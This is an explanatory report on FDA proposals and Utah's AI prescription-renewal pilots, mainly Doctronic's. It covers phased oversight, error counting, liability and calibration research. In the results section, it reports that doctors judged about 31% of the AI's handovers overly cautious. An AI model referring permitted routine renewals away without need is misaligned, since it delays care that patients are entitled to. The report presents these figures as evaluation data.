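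A system can move along the first axis without any change to its software. A program is supervised if a doctor approves every prescription, and it becomes fully autonomous when the doctor stops checking. Neither axis directly measures how soon anyone would notice a mistake. That was a large part of the difference between retinal screening and discharging patients with skin lesions, because retinal patients are due a repeat test in a year and the discharged patients have no repeat test due.

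The FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that is loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) to check its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. It could use stored patient data, standardised patient interactions, a prospective study or "shadow deployment", which is much the same as a silent trial.

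After sale, makers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of cases and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. One reason for reluctance is that, in retinal screening, even a doubling of missed disease is hard to detect from a small clinic's monthly samples.

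Many of these devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company may own and update. The device's maker would have to evaluate the finished product, and the FDA asked how makers could detect and respond to changes in the foundation model. IDx ran its trial on locked software. A maker that rents its model can do the same only if its contract lets it keep using one version.

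The FDA also asked whether agents, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software, need extra evaluation and oversight. It did not propose a separate framework for them, and some agents may not count as medical devices.

Critics mostly object to what the paper leaves out. According to Covington, a developer cannot tell from it whether a particular function is a device, how much evidence each combination of autonomy and harm would require, or how the scheme fits the FDA's three existing risk classes. Lenz's objection is more basic. The paper does not explain how to specify what software should do when its answers vary, and makers need that specification to set the pass marks for testing a device. Some developers are waiting for clarity. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." The chief executive of UpDoc, which uses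 an agent to follow up patients between visits, praised the paper in the same article.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products. Its agreement with the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

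A patient who is running out of blood-pressure tablets signs in, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software matches the name and the drug, then checks a pharmacy database called Surescripts for a newer prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it approves the request, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer the request to a doctor.

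The approved list covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). After a limited number of renewals, patients have to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

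The agreement has three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of the clinical handovers overly cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and the first doctor would not approve about 65 of them without more information. The AI would pass the other 280 requests to a doctor, and doctors would consider up to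 87 of those handovers overly cautious.

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot's status page. Outside testers who tried to attack the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

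The lack of serious incidents is little evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own, because a doctor could stop any dangerous renewal before it went out. Phase one also had only 250 patients, so even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

#### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every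 renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The AMA has also criticised the pilot. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned in January that AI poses serious risks to patients and physicians when it operates without physician input. The AMA's June policy on physician direction is compatible with phase one but hard to reconcile with phase three, when no doctor will see most renewals. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, objects to any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

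Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A state can waive only its own rules, so companies depend on the FDA not intervening.

### The limits compared

Retinal screeners act within six limits that also matter for prescribing. The table compares LumineticsCore with the Doctronic pilot.

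| Limit | LumineticsCore | Doctronic renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | Disease detected, not detected, or no result | Renew a listed drug or hand over |
| Check on inputs | Software measures picture quality | Software confirms identity and prescription, but not the patient's answers |
| Reversible action | Referral, or a retest in 12 months | Up to 90 days of a drug |
| Named human fallback | An eye specialist, if the patient attends | A Doctronic doctor, by telehealth |
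| Countable errors | Outside experts graded wider photographs and scans | Doctronic's doctors review what the AI collected |
| Liable party | The maker, by contract | Patients can sue, but the company's terms disclaim malpractice |

#### Fixed outputs

This limit carries over well to language models, which can discuss anything but whose makers can restrict what they may do at the end of the conversation. In October 2026, Utah allowed a company called Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. Its system can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It treats only adults, offers no oral drugs and excludes severe acne. Choosing among acne creams is a more limited task than renewing prescriptions from a list of 190 drugs, even though a first prescription sounds like a bigger step than a renewal.

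However, the system also talks to the patient, and a drug list does not restrict what it says. It could correctly hand over a request for heart tablets after wrongly telling the patient that a new symptom was harmless. Each additional step also adds a chance of error. If a renewal depended on eight steps, each right 99% of the time, and the errors were unrelated, about 8% of renewals would contain at least one error.

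#### Checking the inputs

Software can detect a blurred photograph, but it has no similar test for what a patient forgets to mention. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but does not reliably show a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The system also cannot take measurements itself. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that Doctronic's AI cannot check the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while a pharmacist can.

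In May the state considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, but recommended a weaker rule. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and would record why anyone declined. The office argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. But in the same memorandum, it proposed regular kidney checks for patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. All three were on the list, so the list still included drugs that need such information.

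#### Reversing an action

A wrong referral wastes an appointment, while a wrong renewal can leave a patient with up to 90 days of an unsuitable drug at home. A doctor can cancel the prescription once someone notices the error, but the patient could have a serious bleed before then. The state also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and screening patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner.

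Refusing a case is also less safe here than in screening. A retinal screening patient who gets no result can usually wait a few weeks for a specialist, but someone with two blood-thinner tablets left cannot wait that long. A handover therefore protects that person only if a doctor responds before the tablets run out.

#### Handing over to a person

Doctronic's system must hand a case to a doctor when it falls outside the guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the doctor works for Doctronic's own telehealth service. The pilot may therefore lose fewer patients at the handoff than retinal screening, where many referred patients never reach the eye clinic.

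One gap in the plan is that if the software cannot confirm who a patient is or read the prescription, it gives them only an email address for technical support. This is similar to sending someone home after an ungradable picture, and the patients this affects may be the ones who find the technology hardest to use.

#### Knowing when to stop

Abstention is probably the hardest limit to build for a language model. A retinal screener can abstain based on image quality, which it checks separately from the diagnosis, but a language model often has to estimate whether its own answer is right. Those estimates are well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

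Medical models have done poorly in tests of this ability. *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on medical exam questions, some with the correct option removed. The models often answered those questions confidently anyway. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) also tested 12 models. They were nearly as confident when wrong as when right, and the weaker models tended to be more confident.

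In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues found that highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Larger models did little better, but giving a model an explicit option to decline helped. Together, the three studies show that a model with a high exam score can still answer when it should abstain. They do not give a failure rate for current systems, because all three used multiple-choice questions and newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

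Poor calibration makes a handover rule much less useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewals would be unsafe, and the system hands the 280 requests it is least sure about to a doctor. If its confidence were unrelated to safety, those 280 would include only about 14 of the unsafe renewals, and the other 36 would be approved without a doctor's review. If its confidence closely tracked safety, nearly all 50 would reach a doctor. The handover rate is 28% in both cases, so Utah's 28% is weak evidence about safety by itself.

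Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found some handovers too cautious. But a looser setting may also approve some requests that doctors thought the system was right to hand over. Doctronic should first test the new setting on past cases and publish how many requests of each kind it would approve.

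Checks outside the model, such as a pharmacy database check or a ban on controlled substances, are more dependable because they work however confident the model is. A second Utah renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, has a fixed list of reasons to stop. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, they include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. Applying this list still depends partly on the model recognising what a patient is hinting at.

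#### Counting errors

IDx-DR's pivotal trial had an independent reference standard, but in Utah the reference standard is the opinion of Doctronic's own doctors, based on information the AI collected. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, the doctor reviewing the case may not know to worry about bleeding.

The pilot's most favourable figure is that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Another weakness of this figure is that a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second doctors sided with the AI in about two-thirds of these disputed cases. If they had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

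In a stronger test, independent doctors would interview and examine a sample of the same patients, with access to the patients' full records but not the AI's decisions. The state has started an independent review, which could settle some of these doubts if the reviewers have more than the AI's notes.

#### The liable party

The state's agreement protects Doctronic and the doctors named on its prescriptions from some licensing penalties, but leaves patients free to sue. Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Accepting liability is not technically harder with language models, since a company can do so for a prescription as the maker of LumineticsCore did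 for a diagnosis.

However, fault may be harder to trace when a patient's answers, a pharmacy record and another company's model all contributed to the decision. Nolla's contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) expressly preserves claims by people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's contract refers to anyone harmed.

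### How far to widen

The best argument for wider autonomy is that many people get little medical attention now. Utah cites an estimate that 22.1% of its adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Renewals without AI don't always involve a careful consultation. Covering doctors often approve them from a queue with limited review, and most states let pharmacists dispense some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than these processes.

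Studies link missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year, but renewals by AI could prevent only some of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That share includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a faster renewal would not help them.

Fast progress in AI strengthens the argument. In Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Rules that assume today's error rates could keep patients waiting for a doctor long after the software has become the safer choice. But each new model needs new evidence, because a trial of last year's version cannot show whether this year's version refers the right patients to a doctor.

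The argument for keeping autonomy narrow is that the system may lack important information about a patient, and a pilot may be too small to reveal rare harms. The state acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the renewal pilot covers. A doctor may also discover during a renewal that a patient is getting worse. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 400, or about 240 people among 100,000 users.

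Nolla's pilot has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To leave its first stage, which covers 100 patients, it needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Even if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. This uncertainty matters less for an acne cream than for a heart drug, because the cream is unlikely to cause serious harm.

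Utah could widen autonomy one group of drugs at a time. Doctronic's original list included both loratadine, a hay fever tablet, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the program's phases count patients regardless of which drugs they take. If 1,250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, there would be fewer than seven per drug. The state could let the system renew hay fever tablets on its own after a short trial, while doctors keep approving renewals of blood thinners until there are enough results for those drugs.
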